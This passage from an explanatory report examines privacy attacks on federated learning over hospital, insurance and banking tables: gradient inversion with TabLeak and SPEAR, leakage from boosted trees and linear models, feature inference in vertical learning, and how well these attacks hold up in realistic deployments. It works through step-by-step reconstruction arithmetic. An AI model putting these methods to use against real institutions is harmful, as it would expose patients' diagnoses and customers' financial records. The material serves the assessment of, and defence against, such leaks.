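The two Flower systems are harder to attack because other clients' trees come between the victim's trees and change the predictions for the victim's records by an amount the attacker can only estimate. In Flower Bagging, the attacker also has to work out which trees came from the same client, by looking for similar values of H at the top of each tree. A curious server operator would already know who sent each tree.

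### How much of the data came back

Di Gennaro and colleagues simulated three clients that jointly trained 100 trees with three to eight levels of tests. They used a stroke dataset of 5,110 people with 11 fields, including the outcome, and a diabetes dataset of 728 people with nine. They counted a field as recovered by the same rule Vero and colleagues used for TabLeak.

The paper reports that the attack reconstructed between 73.05% and 95.63% of the stroke data, but the two figures measure different things. Across all 11 fields, accuracy ranged from 73.05% on Flower Cyclic to 86.86% on NVFlare. The 95.63% is for FedXGBllr and covers only the five fields that matter most for prediction: blood glucose, type of work, urban or rural residence, heart disease and the stroke outcome. Four of the five are categories, and the attacker can calculate the outcome almost directly. Trees do test important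 fields more often, though, so it makes sense that those fields leak more.

On the diabetes data, where every field except the outcome is a measurement, accuracy ranged from 54.45% to 73.37%. The main results for both datasets include no comparison with guessing, which matters in the stroke data for fields such as heart disease, where most people have the same answer. Only 4.87% of the people in that dataset had strokes, so Di Gennaro and colleagues balanced the outcomes with a method that creates artificial patients. Some of the recovered rows may therefore not describe real people.

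Most of the leakage came from the first tree. The later trees added an average of 7.19 percentage points on the stroke data and 1.97 on the diabetes data, so a consortium would gain little privacy by training fewer trees.

In the histogram systems, another client can recover records only from the pooled data, without knowing which hospital they came from. G and H are sums over records, so the server can add the clients' totals and get the same result as if one institution had held all the data. Adding clients gave little protection. In a test on FedTree, the attack's accuracy dropped slightly between three and five clients and then stayed about the same up to 30.

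Pooling hides which hospital a record came from better than it hides whose record it is, because someone who recognises a row does not need to know where it was stored. In a consortium of two, pooling does not hide the hospital, because an attacker that is one of the members can subtract its own totals from the pooled totals.

Differential privacy weakened the attack but did not stop it. Di Gennaro and colleagues suggest that the server should send clients only the chosen tests and leaf values, without G and H, but they have not tested this. Leaf values alone would still leak some information. In the first tree, with a base score of 0.5, the share of patients in a leaf who have the outcome is roughly 0.5 + leaf value / (4η). For the leaf above, this gives 0.64, compared with a true share of 0.7.

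### One update from a linear model

Linear models leaked much less than neural networks in a test by Vero and colleagues. On batches of 32 records from the Adult dataset, the TabLeak attack recovered 79.3% of the fields from a neural network but only 44.5% from a logistic regression, which is worse than guessing (58.0%). An attack adapted from images reached 61.3% on the logistic regression, but only after Vero and colleagues tried many settings and kept the best, which a real attacker could not do. They called linear models "seemingly unbreakable under realistic assumptions".

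A logistic regression works like a single neuron that responds to every record, so it can never isolate one. Its gradient has one number per column, plus one for the bias. For the eight-column hospital table in the first section, a batch of 32 patients gives the attacker nine numbers from which to recover 256 unknown values. Very different batches can produce the same nine numbers, and nothing in the search favors a realistic one. That may be why the search did worse than guessing from how common each value is.

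The protection comes from mixing records, so it disappears for a batch of one, where division recovers the whole record. It is also weak for rare categories. The gradient for a diagnosis column is the sum of p − y over patients with that diagnosis, divided by the batch size. If only one patient in the batch has the diagnosis, a negative gradient reveals that she also had the outcome.

### Many updates from a linear model

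For linear regressions that minimise squared error, such as models of claim sizes or lengths of stay, Diana and colleagues proved that the server's operator needs only to observe a series of updates from one client to calculate the model that client would have reached by training alone.

When a client uses all its records in every step, each exchange obeys the same equation:

w_in = w* + A (w_in − w_out)

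The server sends the weights w_in, and the client returns w_out. The client's best-fitting weights, w*, and the matrix A depend only on its records and the training settings, so they stay the same from round to round. If the model has d weights, each row of the equation relating w_in to w_out has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 exchanges are enough to solve for them.

Suppose the one-weight model that Hospital A trained in the first section is a regression of this kind. The hospital received 1.0 and returned 0.9. In the next round it receives 0.95 and returns, say, 0.86. The operator has two equations:

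1.0 = w* + A × 0.10

0.95 = w* + A × 0.09

Subtracting one from the other gives A = 5, so w* = 0.5. The joint model's weight may never come near 0.5, but the operator now knows the weight that training on the hospital's patients alone would have produced. Such a closely fitted model also helps an attacker carry out the attribute inference described in the previous section.

The operator can learn more than w* from this calculation. If the client takes one step per round, A also gives the average product of every pair of columns in the client's table. For two one-hot columns, that average is the share of patients in both categories, such as diabetes and stroke. The operator knows how many records the hospital has, so it can turn the share into a count of patients, which may be one.

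With smaller batches, the operator gets only an approximation of w*, which improves as batches grow. Recovering w* from a table with 1,000 diagnosis codes takes more than 1,000 exchanges, while Diana and colleagues trained for 100 rounds in their main experiments. The result also requires that no column be a linear combination of the others, and one-hot columns break this condition unless the client drops one category per field. The proof does not cover logistic regression, where A changes as the weights change.

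### Solving for another party's fields

In vertical learning, one party, usually the one with the outcomes, receives the model's prediction for each customer. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* that this party can sometimes calculate the other parties' data from the prediction. They assume that this party also knows the model's weights, because a bank has to be able to explain its decisions.

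For a logistic regression, the attack takes a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose a bank and another lender score loan applicants together. The bank's only field is income, with a weight of −0.4, and the lender's is the number of missed payments, with a weight of 0.6. An applicant with a scaled income of 1.0 gets a default probability of 0.69. The bank converts this into log-odds, the quantity that the model adds up:

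ln(0.69 / 0.31) = 0.8 = −0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × missed payments

The applicant has missed (0.8 + 0.4) / 0.6 = 2 payments. The attack works on people who apply long after training ends, and encrypting the calculation does not prevent it, because the bank is supposed to receive the score.

A yes-or-no model gives one equation per person, so it can reveal one unknown field exactly. A model with c possible outcomes gives c − 1 equations and can reveal c − 1 fields. With 11 outcomes, Luo and colleagues recovered ten hidden fields without error. This limit applies to fields that can take any value. If the fields are yes-or-no, the bank can sometimes recover more by trying every combination. For example, two such fields with weights of 0.6 and 1.1 can add only 0, 0.6, 1.1 or 1.7 to the total, so one score reveals both.

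Rounding scores to one decimal place made the attack worse than random guessing, but rounding to three barely affected it. Rounding did little against a second attack by Luo and colleagues, which trains a neural network on many customers' scores to estimate the hidden fields. That attack relies largely on correlations between the bank's own fields and the hidden ones, so some of its success is ordinary prediction, as with attribute inference. The baseline was also easy to beat, because it guessed random values without regard to how common they are.

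With a single decision tree, the bank can rule out paths that contradict its own data. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a customer's age and income leave two of five paths possible, and the prediction rules out one of those. The remaining path shows that the customer has more than 5,000 on deposit with the other company.

Later attacks need less knowledge of the model. *Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Rassouli, Varasteh and Gündüz, 2022) showed that an attacker who knows only the signs of a logistic regression's weights can recover a single hidden field perfectly, given enough predictions. *Comprehensive Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning During Prediction* (Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags, 2022) reduced the error of Luo and colleagues' attacks to as little as a third of its previous value, and also showed that attacks are possible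 without access to the model.

### Leaks during vertical training

Vertical training can also reveal the outcomes. In many systems for logistic regression, each party receives the gradient for its own columns, even if the rest of the calculation is encrypted. That gradient is a sum of the party's records, each multiplied by an unknown number. Hu and colleagues point out that a party can solve for those numbers if it has at least as many columns as the batch has records. Early in training, when the weights are small, the sign of each number shows whether the customer in that record had the outcome.

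If the partners in ASTRI's clinic trial had trained a logistic regression this way, the clinic, with its 36 fields, could have learned who had filed a claim in batches of up to 36 customers. A dishonest party can raise this limit about 31-fold by hiding extra calculations inside the encrypted messages. The clinic's limit would then have been 1,116 customers, more than it shared with the insurer, so it could have learned this for any batch size. However, the proof assumes continuous fields, and columns of zeros and ones could make the equations unsolvable.

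Conversely, the party with the outcomes can recover its partner's values, but only if the partner holds a single field. Hu and colleagues proved that if the partner holds two or more fields, infinitely many sets of values fit the information that the party with the outcomes receives.

Boosted trees have a similar problem, because the party with the outcomes has to share g and h for every customer. In the first tree, with a base score of 0.5, g is −0.5 for everyone with the outcome and 0.5 for everyone else. *Bilateral Differentially Private Vertical Federated Boosted Decision Trees* (2025) warns that sending these numbers unencrypted would seriously leak the outcomes. Xu and colleagues encrypt them, so the other party can add them up by bin without reading them. The party with the outcomes still decrypts the totals, which depend on its partner's data. *Vertical Federated Learning* (2022),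 a survey, lists an attack on SecureBoost, an encrypted system of this type. According to Hu and colleagues, such attacks can reveal part of the customers' ranking on a hidden field.

*CausShield* (2026) proposes a defence in which parties send only the part of their intermediate results that is causally related to the outcome. *PRIVEE* (Madabushi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) alters the scores at random but keeps the possible outcomes in the same order of likelihood. In its tests, the attacker's error was up to 30 times as high as under the best competing defence. A lender could still use such scores to approve or refuse loans, but not to price them, because a price depends on the probability itself. The protection also wears off if the bank repeatedly requests a score for the same customer, so the parties would have to limit repeat requests.

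## Are tables more exposed than images or text, and which fields and people are most at risk?

Privacy risk may depend on the type of data as well as the type of model. Vero and colleagues call federated learning on tables excessively vulnerable, while Diana and colleagues aim to challenge the impression that tables are less vulnerable than images or text. There is little direct evidence for either view. When researchers ran the same attack on tables and photographs, the results were similar for small batches, but photographs leaked more in one test with larger batches. A clearer difference is that partly recovered data can be more useful to an attacker when it comes from a table, because a few correct fields may identify a patient or reveal a diagnosis.

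### Why tables might leak more

An attacker who inverts a hospital's update knows what each column means, because the clients agreed on the layout. Categorical fields also have few possible values. In the hospital table from the first section, sex has two and diagnosis has four, so there are eight combinations. By comparison, a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, a common size in this research, contains 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values.

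Table rows also have fewer values than images, but this helps the attacker less than it might seem to, because a shorter row produces a shorter gradient. Vero and colleagues attacked a network with 100 neurons in its first layer. For a batch of 32 records from the Adult census data, which has 105 columns after one-hot encoding, that layer's gradient has 10,600 numbers, and the attacker must recover 3,360 unknown values. For 32 small photographs, the gradient would have 307,300 numbers for 98,304 unknowns. In both cases, the attacker has about three numbers per unknown.

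The attacker's advantage comes from how the table is encoded. Adult's 105 columns hold only 14 facts about each person, so the attacker has to recover 448 values for a batch of 32 people, not 3,360. Longer rows lowered TabLeak's accuracy but not its lead over guessing. On the synthetic table with 250 fields, it recovered 70.0% of fields in batches of 16 and 40.0% in batches of 64, compared with 89.9% and 73.4% on Adult.

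### Why they might leak less

Incorrectly reconstructed table rows look plausible, and attackers have less general knowledge to help them avoid these errors. Attacks on photographs assume that neighbouring pixels are alike, and attacks on text use language models to favour sentences that make sense, but no general rule of this kind exists for tables.

*SPEAR* also works only on batches with no more records than the table has columns. This condition fails when a client computes one gradient on 2,048 people, as in the tests by Diana and colleagues, but it holds for tables more often than they suggest. Health Heritage has 110 columns after encoding, Adult 105, German Credit 63 and Lawschool Admissions 39, so a batch of 32 meets the condition on all four.

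The true limit is somewhat lower, because *SPEAR* also requires that no record be a weighted sum of the others, and some one-hot columns can be calculated from the rest. In the hospital table, the two sex columns add up to 1 for every patient, and so do the four diagnosis columns. Any one of these six columns can therefore be calculated from the other five, so the attack can separate at most seven patients, although the table has eight columns. If nobody in the batch has asthma, that column is all zeros and the limit falls to six. By the same reasoning, the limit for Adult is 97 records, because its eight categorical fields reduce the limit by seven and the duplicate education column reduces it by one more. The limit is usually lower still, since most batches include nobody from most of the countries listed.

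*SPEAR* tests its attack on one table, the Adult census dataset. On batches of 16, the attack recovered every categorical field, compared with 97% for TabLeak, and took 0.4 minutes instead of 2.6. Its average error on the continuous fields was 20.4, compared with 4,922.7 for TabLeak, but the census weight fnlwgt probably dominates both averages because its values run into the hundreds of thousands.

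Its successor, *SPEAR++* (2025), replaces the slow random search with a faster optimisation. It rebuilt every test batch of 65 records when the network had 1,000 neurons in each layer, and every batch of 150 when it had 4,000. Those tests used only small photographs, which have so many columns that the limit never applied. It is unclear how well the faster method would work on one-hot columns.

Attacks that isolate one record at a time reach only the records at the edge of the batch, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi give a formula for how many to expect there. If the data has F columns that follow bell curves, the number at the edge of a batch of B records grows roughly as

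(log B)^((F − 1) / 2)

With three columns this is just log B, so going from 100 records to 10,000 only doubles the number at the edge.

However, the formula assumes continuous columns, and categorical columns behave differently. A neuron with weights of 1 for "female" and "heart failure", 0 for everything else and a bias of −1.5 responds only to women with heart failure. It is always possible to construct a neuron like this for a person whose combination of categories is unique in the batch, whatever their age or income. A malicious operator can set the weights to do this, while an honest-but-curious one depends on some neuron isolating the person by chance.

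### The same attack on both kinds of data

Published results are hard to compare because they use different measures. Image papers often report similarity in decibels, text papers count recovered words, and Vero and colleagues count recovered fields. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), which studied image models, leaves open whether its conclusions apply to other types of data. Three papers come closest to a direct comparison, as each tried an exact attack on both photographs and tables.

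| Attack | Photographs | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| *SPEAR*, curious operator | 99% of batches of 20, on each of four collections | Every categorical field in Adult batches of 16 |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, curious operator | 94% to 100% of ImageNet photographs, in batches of up to 128 | Every HARUS record in batches of 64, but 47.5% in batches of 128 |
| Diana and colleagues, malicious operator | A client's whole dataset in 12 rounds | Whole datasets of incomes and house sales in 11 rounds or fewer, but not all of HARUS |

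The type of data made little difference when the operator was malicious or the batches were small. At a batch size of 128, the curious operator's attack recovered more photographs than table rows, but the rows came from HARUS, whose 561 columns of motion readings don't closely resemble a bank's records. The experiments in the three papers were not designed to compare types of data, so their networks and batches are suited to the attacks instead.

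*Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (2026) describes a test on health text in which a malicious server adds a small layer at the point where a language model turns words into numbers. The server's operator calculates those numbers from the layer's gradient and looks up the matching words. The attack's accuracy fell as batches grew from 64 to 128 to 256, as it does for tables. A recovered report may expose more than a recovered table row, because it describes a patient's condition in sentences.

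### Categories leak more than amounts

Vero and colleagues found that the TabLeak attack recovered continuous fields in the Adult dataset up to 30 percentage points less accurately than categorical fields at the same batch size. Their other three datasets also showed a gap.

The attack adjusts its dummy records until their gradient matches the client's, and categorical fields affect that match more than numeric ones. Once encoded, the Adult dataset's eight categorical fields fill 99 of its 105 columns, so a wrong occupation or marital status usually changes the gradient more than a wrong age.

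Second, the attacker can identify a category as long as the correct one gets the largest share. If the attack gives heart failure, the true diagnosis, a share of 0.4 and each of the other diagnoses 0.2, the attacker picks heart failure and is exactly right. But a reconstructed number has to be close to the true value. Under the paper's scoring rule, a reconstructed age for the 62-year-old in the hospital table would count as correct only between about 57 and 67, and her nine-day stay only between 7.7 and 10.3 days.

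The scoring method may explain part of the gap. If a field follows a bell curve, one person's value falls within the tolerance of another's only about 18% of the time. For an evenly split yes-or-no field, a random guess is right half the time. An attack that learned nothing could therefore score about 30 points lower on the continuous field. Adult's capital gains and losses narrow the gap, because they are zero for most people and easy to guess. Vero and colleagues compare raw accuracy for the two types of field, so their result does not show how much more the gradient reveals about categorical fields.

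The gap in accuracy between categorical and continuous fields is widest where the attacker is least certain. In batches of 32 records from the Adult dataset, TabLeak correctly recovered 99.1% of the categorical fields and 94.2% of the continuous fields on which its attempts agreed most. In the quarter with the least agreement, it recovered 75.5% of the categorical fields and 43.6% of the continuous fields.

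Decision trees showed a similar pattern. Di Gennaro and colleagues recovered more of the stroke data, which is mostly categories, than of the diabetes data, which is mostly measurements. An exact attack recovers the whole row, including precise amounts such as income, so banks cannot rely on amounts being safer than categories.

Vero and colleagues point out that sensitive facts are often categories, such as race or the result of a test for a sexually transmitted infection. They suggest looking for safer ways to represent them.

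### What the tests cover in each sector

Researchers have tested attacks on real hospital data, so the evidence on diagnoses does not depend on census benchmarks. Osterberg Nilsson and colleagues used MIMIC-IV hospital records, and Di Gennaro and colleagues used stroke data that includes heart disease. The evidence on laboratory results is thinner and comes mainly from blood glucose and the other measurements in the stroke and diabetes data.

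An HIV result is a yes-or-no field, like sex in Adult, but the census figures do not apply to it. Almost everyone tests negative, so an attack can score well by filling in "negative" for every row.

The risk to prescriptions is largely an extrapolation, though McMahan and colleagues noted the same mechanism for typed words. If a table has one column per drug and the client leaves the zeros as zeros, the operator can list the drugs that appear in a batch without separating the patients' records. An HIV drug on the list reveals that the hospital is treating someone for HIV, and in a batch of ten patients the operator has only ten candidates.

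Researchers have studied income more than any other financial field, but the data, including the Californian incomes that Diana and colleagues recovered, comes from censuses, not banks. The closest test for credit history is German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 customers. TabLeak's accuracy on it in batches of 32 rose from 84.2% to 99.8% when Vero and colleagues used a larger network with three hidden layers of 400 neurons. A lender's table has similar columns but usually far more customers.

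The biggest gap in the research is on transactions. The attacks described so far ran mostly on tables with one row per person, but a payments table has many rows for each customer. A single batch could contain several payments by the same person. An attacker who recovered them would have part of that person's spending history, which may be more revealing than any one row. Swift's trial used artificial transactions, so even a successful attack on it would not have measured this risk.

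In insurance, smoking status has been tested most directly, in an attribute inference experiment by Diana, Marfoq and colleagues, although ordinary prediction may explain much of the attack's success. On Health Heritage, a dataset of insurance claims, TabLeak's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 85.7% with the larger network.

The risk to claim amounts is extrapolated from results on incomes and house prices. The exact attack should carry over, because its arithmetic does not depend on what the amount measures. TabLeak's accuracy figures carry over less well, because the error it accepts as correct grows with the spread of the values. If a few very large claims raised the standard deviation to $10,000, any answer within $3,190 would count as correct, including "no claim" for a customer who had claimed $3,000.

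### Matching a row to a person

A recovered row has no name, but its values may fit only one person. In *Estimating the Success of Re-identifications in Incomplete Datasets Using Generative Models*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) estimated that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to re-identify 99.98% of Americans correctly in any dataset. In *Unique in the Shopping Mall*, de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015) studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people and found that the times and places of four payments were enough to single out 90% of them. Knowing the prices as well raised the risk of re-identification by 22% on average.

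Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2016) published a comment on the card study, arguing that established anonymisation techniques would have protected these people. One such technique, k-anonymity, coarsens the data until every record shares its identifying values with several others. De Montjoye and Pentland replied that such methods fail on data as detailed as real purchase histories.

Someone who is unique in a dataset may not be unique in the population. If a bank has only some of a country's cardholders, a customer of another bank might fit the same description. Rocher and colleagues built their model to estimate how likely a match is to be correct when the dataset covers only part of the population. Their headline figure still assumes that the attacker knows all 15 attributes and that the values are accurate.

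Rows reconstructed from a gradient may contain errors. If an attack gets each field right 79% of the time and the errors are independent, all five fields used to match a row to a person will be right only 31% of the time. An age counted as correct may also be off by four years. Matching is harder still because tables prepared for training often hold an age instead of a date of birth. Exact attacks avoid the errors, but they can't recover details that the training table leaves out.

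In federated learning, the operator also knows which client sent the update, a clue that a published dataset may lack. Suppose that half of all patients are women, 10% are within a few years of 62, 3% have heart failure and 5% stayed about nine days. If these facts are independent, 0.0075% of patients fit all four. That is 375 people in a national dataset of 5 million patients, but fewer than one on average in a hospital with 10,000, so a real row with these values from that hospital probably matches only one patient there.

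The attacker still needs a source that links some of those facts to a name. A consortium member that runs the server may already have one in its own customer files. An insurer might know that a policyholder was in that hospital for nine days and learn the diagnosis from the recovered row. Neighbours and employers often know such facts, but they are much less likely to have access to the updates.

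### The people and institutions most exposed

People with unusual records tend to be the first to stand out. In a batch of 512 photographs, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi found that the most selective neurons in an untrained network, those that responded to fewer than four photographs, were activated by atypical ones, many of them unusually dark. Typical photographs were singled out late or never. In a table, the equivalent records would be those of patients with rare diagnoses, or customers with very high incomes or claims.

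One-hot encoding further exposes patients in rare categories. If only one patient in a batch has a certain diagnosis, the gradient for that column contains only her contribution. In the earlier example with two patients, the asthma column's gradient was −0.1, exactly what the asthma patient added to the neuron's bias gradient. The neuron's total bias gradient was −0.4, so the other patient had activated it too. The operator can look for a neuron where these two gradients are equal. The patient with the rare diagnosis is almost certainly the only one who activated that neuron, and dividing its weight gradients by its bias gradient returns her whole record.

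Small institutions are exposed for several reasons. Their updates combine data from fewer people, and they may not have enough records for large batches. A clinic with 60 patients and a table of 110 columns could meet *SPEAR*'s column condition even if it used all its records in one gradient. In the national income experiment, clients with fewer records were more exposed to attribute inference. A recovered row is also easier to match to a patient because there are fewer patients it could describe. Rare-disease centres face all these risks, and their patients also have unusual diagnoses.

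Thefts from ordinary databases show what can happen once such records get out. In 2020, patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, received ransom demands from someone who had their therapy records. In 2022, criminals who had broken into Medibank, an Australian health insurer, published customers' claims, including some for abortions and addiction treatment. Neither case involved federated learning, and a few rows recovered by inversion would rarely be as detailed as therapy notes. But people can lose a job or a relationship over a diagnosis alone, and a medical history, unlike a stolen card number, can't be replaced. A list of people in debt is also useful to fraudsters.

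Incorrectly reconstructed records can also cause harm. If an attacker matches a blended or badly reconstructed record to a real person, that person may have to deny a false diagnosis or default, and disproving it could mean disclosing the true record. Vero and colleagues add that institutions could lose the trust on which their services depend. Patients who doubt that a hospital can keep their information private may withhold details their doctors need.

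## Do the attacks work under the conditions of a real deployment?

Attacks on tabular data work best under six conditions. The client uses small batches, sends a single gradient per round and receives an untrained model. The attacker knows the outcomes (labels), knows how the client turned its records into numbers, and sees each client's update separately. A consortium of hospitals or banks meets some of these conditions, but rarely all of them.

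| Condition | Does a consortium of hospitals or banks meet it? |
|---|---|
| Small batches | Often. Researchers treat 16 and 32 as realistic sizes, and a small clinic cannot fill large batches. |
| One gradient per round | Not usually, because most systems use FedAvg. Members with fast connections could choose FedSGD. |
| Untrained model | Yes in the first rounds, if the members train from scratch. |
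| Known labels | Not directly, but the operator can estimate them from the update. |
| Known preprocessing | Mostly. Members must agree on the columns, though they can keep their means and standard deviations private. |
| Each client's update visible | Yes, unless the members encrypt or mask their updates. |

When a client takes several local steps, knowing the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the data also helps the attacker. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, call this knowledge a strong assumption, because clients do not have to tell the server their settings. The assumption is weaker in a consortium, where members usually agree on a training plan and the server distributes it. Keeping the settings secret may not help much anyway, since when Du and colleagues hid the batch settings from their attacker, the reconstructed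 photographs were about as close to the originals as before.

The attacker also needs the exact version of the model that the client started from. In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) could not reconstruct a chest X-ray without it. The server's operator has every version, but an intruder who stole only a file of old updates would not have them.

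### Simulating a client's training

Dimitrov and colleagues get around the hidden local steps of FedAvg by replaying the client's training on dummy records. Suppose a clinic has six patients and makes two passes through them in batches of three, so that it takes four steps. The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker estimates how many patients had each outcome. This depends on the model's average predictions, which shift during training. The attacker measures them on the model the clinic received and on the one it returned, and assumes they changed evenly in between.
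2. The attacker creates two sets of six dummy records, one for each pass, and splits each set into two batches.
3. Starting from the model the clinic received, the attacker takes four training steps on the dummy batches.
4. The attacker compares the resulting change in the weights with the clinic's real change, using the cosine loss.
5. The attacker works back through all four steps to find how a small change to each dummy entry would alter the loss, adjusts the entries and returns to step 3.
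6. When the search ends, the attacker pairs up the most similar records from the two sets and averages each pair.

The attacker does not know which patients' records were in the same batch, so the attack divides the records into batches at random and keeps that split. Dimitrov and colleagues found that most splits lead to similar model weights at the end of a pass through the data.

The clinic used the same six patients in both passes, which gives the attacker another clue. Whatever order the clinic used, the average record must be the same in each pass. The attack therefore adds a penalty that grows as the averages drift apart:

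penalty = (1 / E²) Σₐ Σ_b D(mₐ, m_b)

Here E is the number of passes, mₐ and m_b are the average dummy records in passes a and b, and D is the distance between them.

Dimitrov and colleagues tested the attack on clients with 50 images of handwritten characters each. After each client had trained for ten passes over its images in batches of five, or 100 local steps, the attack recovered 65.5% of the images when the attacker knew how many had each label. An attack that treated the whole update as one gradient recovered 8.3%. The paper's headline figure for this setting is lower, at more than 45%, apparently because the attacker also has to estimate the labels.

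More local training did not always protect the client. With a single pass over the client's data, the attack recovered only 42.3% of the images. Dimitrov and colleagues suggest that extra passes help the attacker because each image contributes to the update several times. Very long training did weaken the attack. With batches of one image and 500 steps, it recovered 49.5% of the handwritten characters and 12.2% of the small colour photographs. The networks in all these tests were untrained, and the attacker knew the client's settings.

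### TabLeak against FedAvg

Vero and colleagues combined this simulation with TabLeak and attacked clients that each held 32 records from the Adult census data. The table gives the percentage of fields recovered, compared with 57.7% for guessing.

| Batches per pass | One pass | Five passes | Ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 72.8 |
| 2 | 79.2 | 75.6 | 73.1 |
| 4 | 79.7 | 76.2 | 73.7 |

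After clients made ten passes over their data, TabLeak still got about ten of a person's 14 fields right, compared with eight for guessing. The extra passes cut its lead over guessing by about a third, from 23 percentage points to 15. Splitting the records into more batches made almost no difference. The older attack by Geiping and colleagues did no better than guessing once clients made five or more passes, so a test that used only that attack would have made FedAvg look safe.

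However, these clients were very small, and the attacker knew the true labels. Hospital A in the first section takes a similar number of local steps, 30, but has 300 patients. Du and colleagues proved that if a gradient has fewer numbers than the batch has unknown values, at least one other batch produces the same gradient. The network that Vero and colleagues attacked has about 21,000 weights and biases, and each Adult record has 105 values after encoding, so the limit is about 200 records, which Hospital A would exceed.

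This limit is less reassuring for tables than for photographs. The alternative batch in the proof can contain any numbers, but each one-hot field in a real table has exactly one 1, which rules out most of the alternatives. An attacker might therefore still recover much of a larger table. The FedAvg experiment did not test a larger table.

### Larger networks and later rounds

A larger network also raises the limit, because its gradient contains more numbers. Vero and colleagues attacked a network with three hidden layers of 400 neurons. It has about 364,000 weights and biases, enough by the same count for nearly 3,500 Adult records. On batches of 32, TabLeak recovered 89.6% of the fields, compared with 79.3% from the smaller network. The attack by Geiping and colleagues recovered 89.2%, so a method designed for tables offers little advantage against a large network. Vero and colleagues recommend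 keeping models small.

Training has the opposite effect. In another experiment, Vero and colleagues attacked single gradients from batches of 32 as training went on.

| Epoch of training | TabLeak | Geiping and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.1 | 67.8 |
| 5 | 76.4 | 64.5 |
| 10 | 74.5 | 60.9 |
| 15 | 64.5 | 57.8 |

Guessing gets 58.0% on batches of this size. By epoch 15, TabLeak's lead over guessing had shrunk to about one field per person.

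Each of these experiments relaxes one or two of the conditions that favour the attacker and keeps the rest. A working consortium would often combine several local training passes, a partly trained model and hundreds of records per client. TabLeak would probably do worse under that combination than in any of these tests, but they do not show by how much.

### What the sceptics tested

Several research groups have argued that gradient inversion is much less dangerous in practice than in the laboratory, but nearly all their evidence comes from images.

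Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, noticed that the code for the attack by Geiping and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the mean and variance of each batch, which clients need not share. Many image networks use these statistics for batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network. When Huang and colleagues withheld them, the attack lost detail on a batch of 16 small photographs and could not produce a recognisable copy of even one high-resolution photograph.

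This objection is weaker for tables. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that shallow networks may not need batch normalisation, and most attacks on tables target shallow networks. TabLeak also works without the batch's statistics. It recovered 83.7% of the fields from a convolutional network with one batch normalisation layer, and 71.4% from a fully connected network with two such layers.

Huang and colleagues also questioned whether the attacker would know the labels. When many images in a batch shared a label, the methods they examined could not determine how many. Later methods can estimate these counts, and having to estimate them lowered TabLeak's accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points on batches of 32.

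Huang and colleagues warned that batches smaller than 32 are unsafe against the strongest attack, even with some weak defences. They estimated that attacking a batch of 128 small images takes about 15 minutes on a single graphics card, so the computing time would not deter an attacker.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues came closer to a hospital setting by simulating nine clients that trained a model to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Eight clients had between 8 and 512 X-rays and used batches of four or eight, and the ninth had a single X-ray. Only the ninth client's data leaked. The attack started from an average of public X-rays, and for the other eight clients its reconstructions resembled the real X-rays less than that average did. Late in training, some reconstructions looked like genuine X-rays but matched no patient in the data, like the plausible but false rows that attacks on tables produce.

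This is good evidence that even modest amounts of data protect X-rays from this kind of attack. The researchers work at Nvidia, which makes the FLARE toolkit they used, so they have an interest in the result. But they published their code, and they gave their attacker more help than many servers would get.

Du and colleagues tested the leading image attacks and called them "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". On batches of four small photographs, one attack failed once the client took two local steps instead of one, and another failed by four steps. But this conclusion depends on their threshold for failure. They scored the reconstructions with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to a person, and treated any score above 0.1 as unrecognisable. Huang and colleagues reported an average of 0.45 for undefended batches of 32 and still described the reconstructions as visually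 similar to the originals. Versions of LPIPS differ, so the scores may not be directly comparable, but such a wide gap suggests that some reconstructions Du and colleagues counted as failures could still have revealed something.

Du and colleagues' attacks could recover the outline of a clock but not the time it showed, and the background of a sign but not its text. A reconstructed photograph can therefore look accurate while everything private in it is missing. In a table, however, every field is a detail like the time or the text, so a correctly recovered diagnosis already reveals the private information.

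Guo and colleagues also found that passive attacks on images need few assumptions but perform poorly, and that FedAvg with several local steps resists them. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* concludes that reconstructing images from modern vision networks is improbable even when the client trains on one image at a time. However, the attack on one network failed only because the software stored numbers with too few digits, and it worked once the researchers used double precision, so failed attacks should be interpreted with caution.

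The broadest review, *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), reaches more mixed conclusions. Carletti and colleagues surveyed 107 publications and sorted the attackers into eight types by what they know and can do. They found that passive attacks depend heavily on the network, the batch size and the stage of training. But they also warn that standard measures of image similarity often understate the privacy risk, and that malicious servers can now alter models in ways that are hard to detect. The attacks with altered models showed that large batches offer little protection against such servers.

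There are fewer tests on health and financial tables, and they only partly support the sceptics. When Osterberg Nilsson and colleagues tested the attacks on real hospital records, larger batches reduced the leakage but did not stop it. None of the studies described so far tested the attacks on a bank's own customer records.

### Early rounds and partial leaks

Attacks weaken as training goes on, but Vero and colleagues point out that the operator can attack at the start. This argument is strong in a consortium, because hospitals and banks take part in nearly every round, so the operator receives updates from all of them while the model is still untrained.

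Starting from a model already trained on public data would let members avoid the untrained stage, but it may not be safer. In the X-ray experiment, the clients started from a network already trained on ordinary photographs, and the single X-ray leaked more clearly in later rounds than in earlier ones. Recognisable reconstructions were less likely when the network started from scratch. Hatamizadeh and colleagues suggest that a better-trained network has learned more useful features, and that unusual images, which it still gets wrong, dominate the later updates. With networks trained from scratch on small photographs, Du and colleagues found that attacks worked less well in later rounds, and in one case stopped working after about 15 of 100 rounds.

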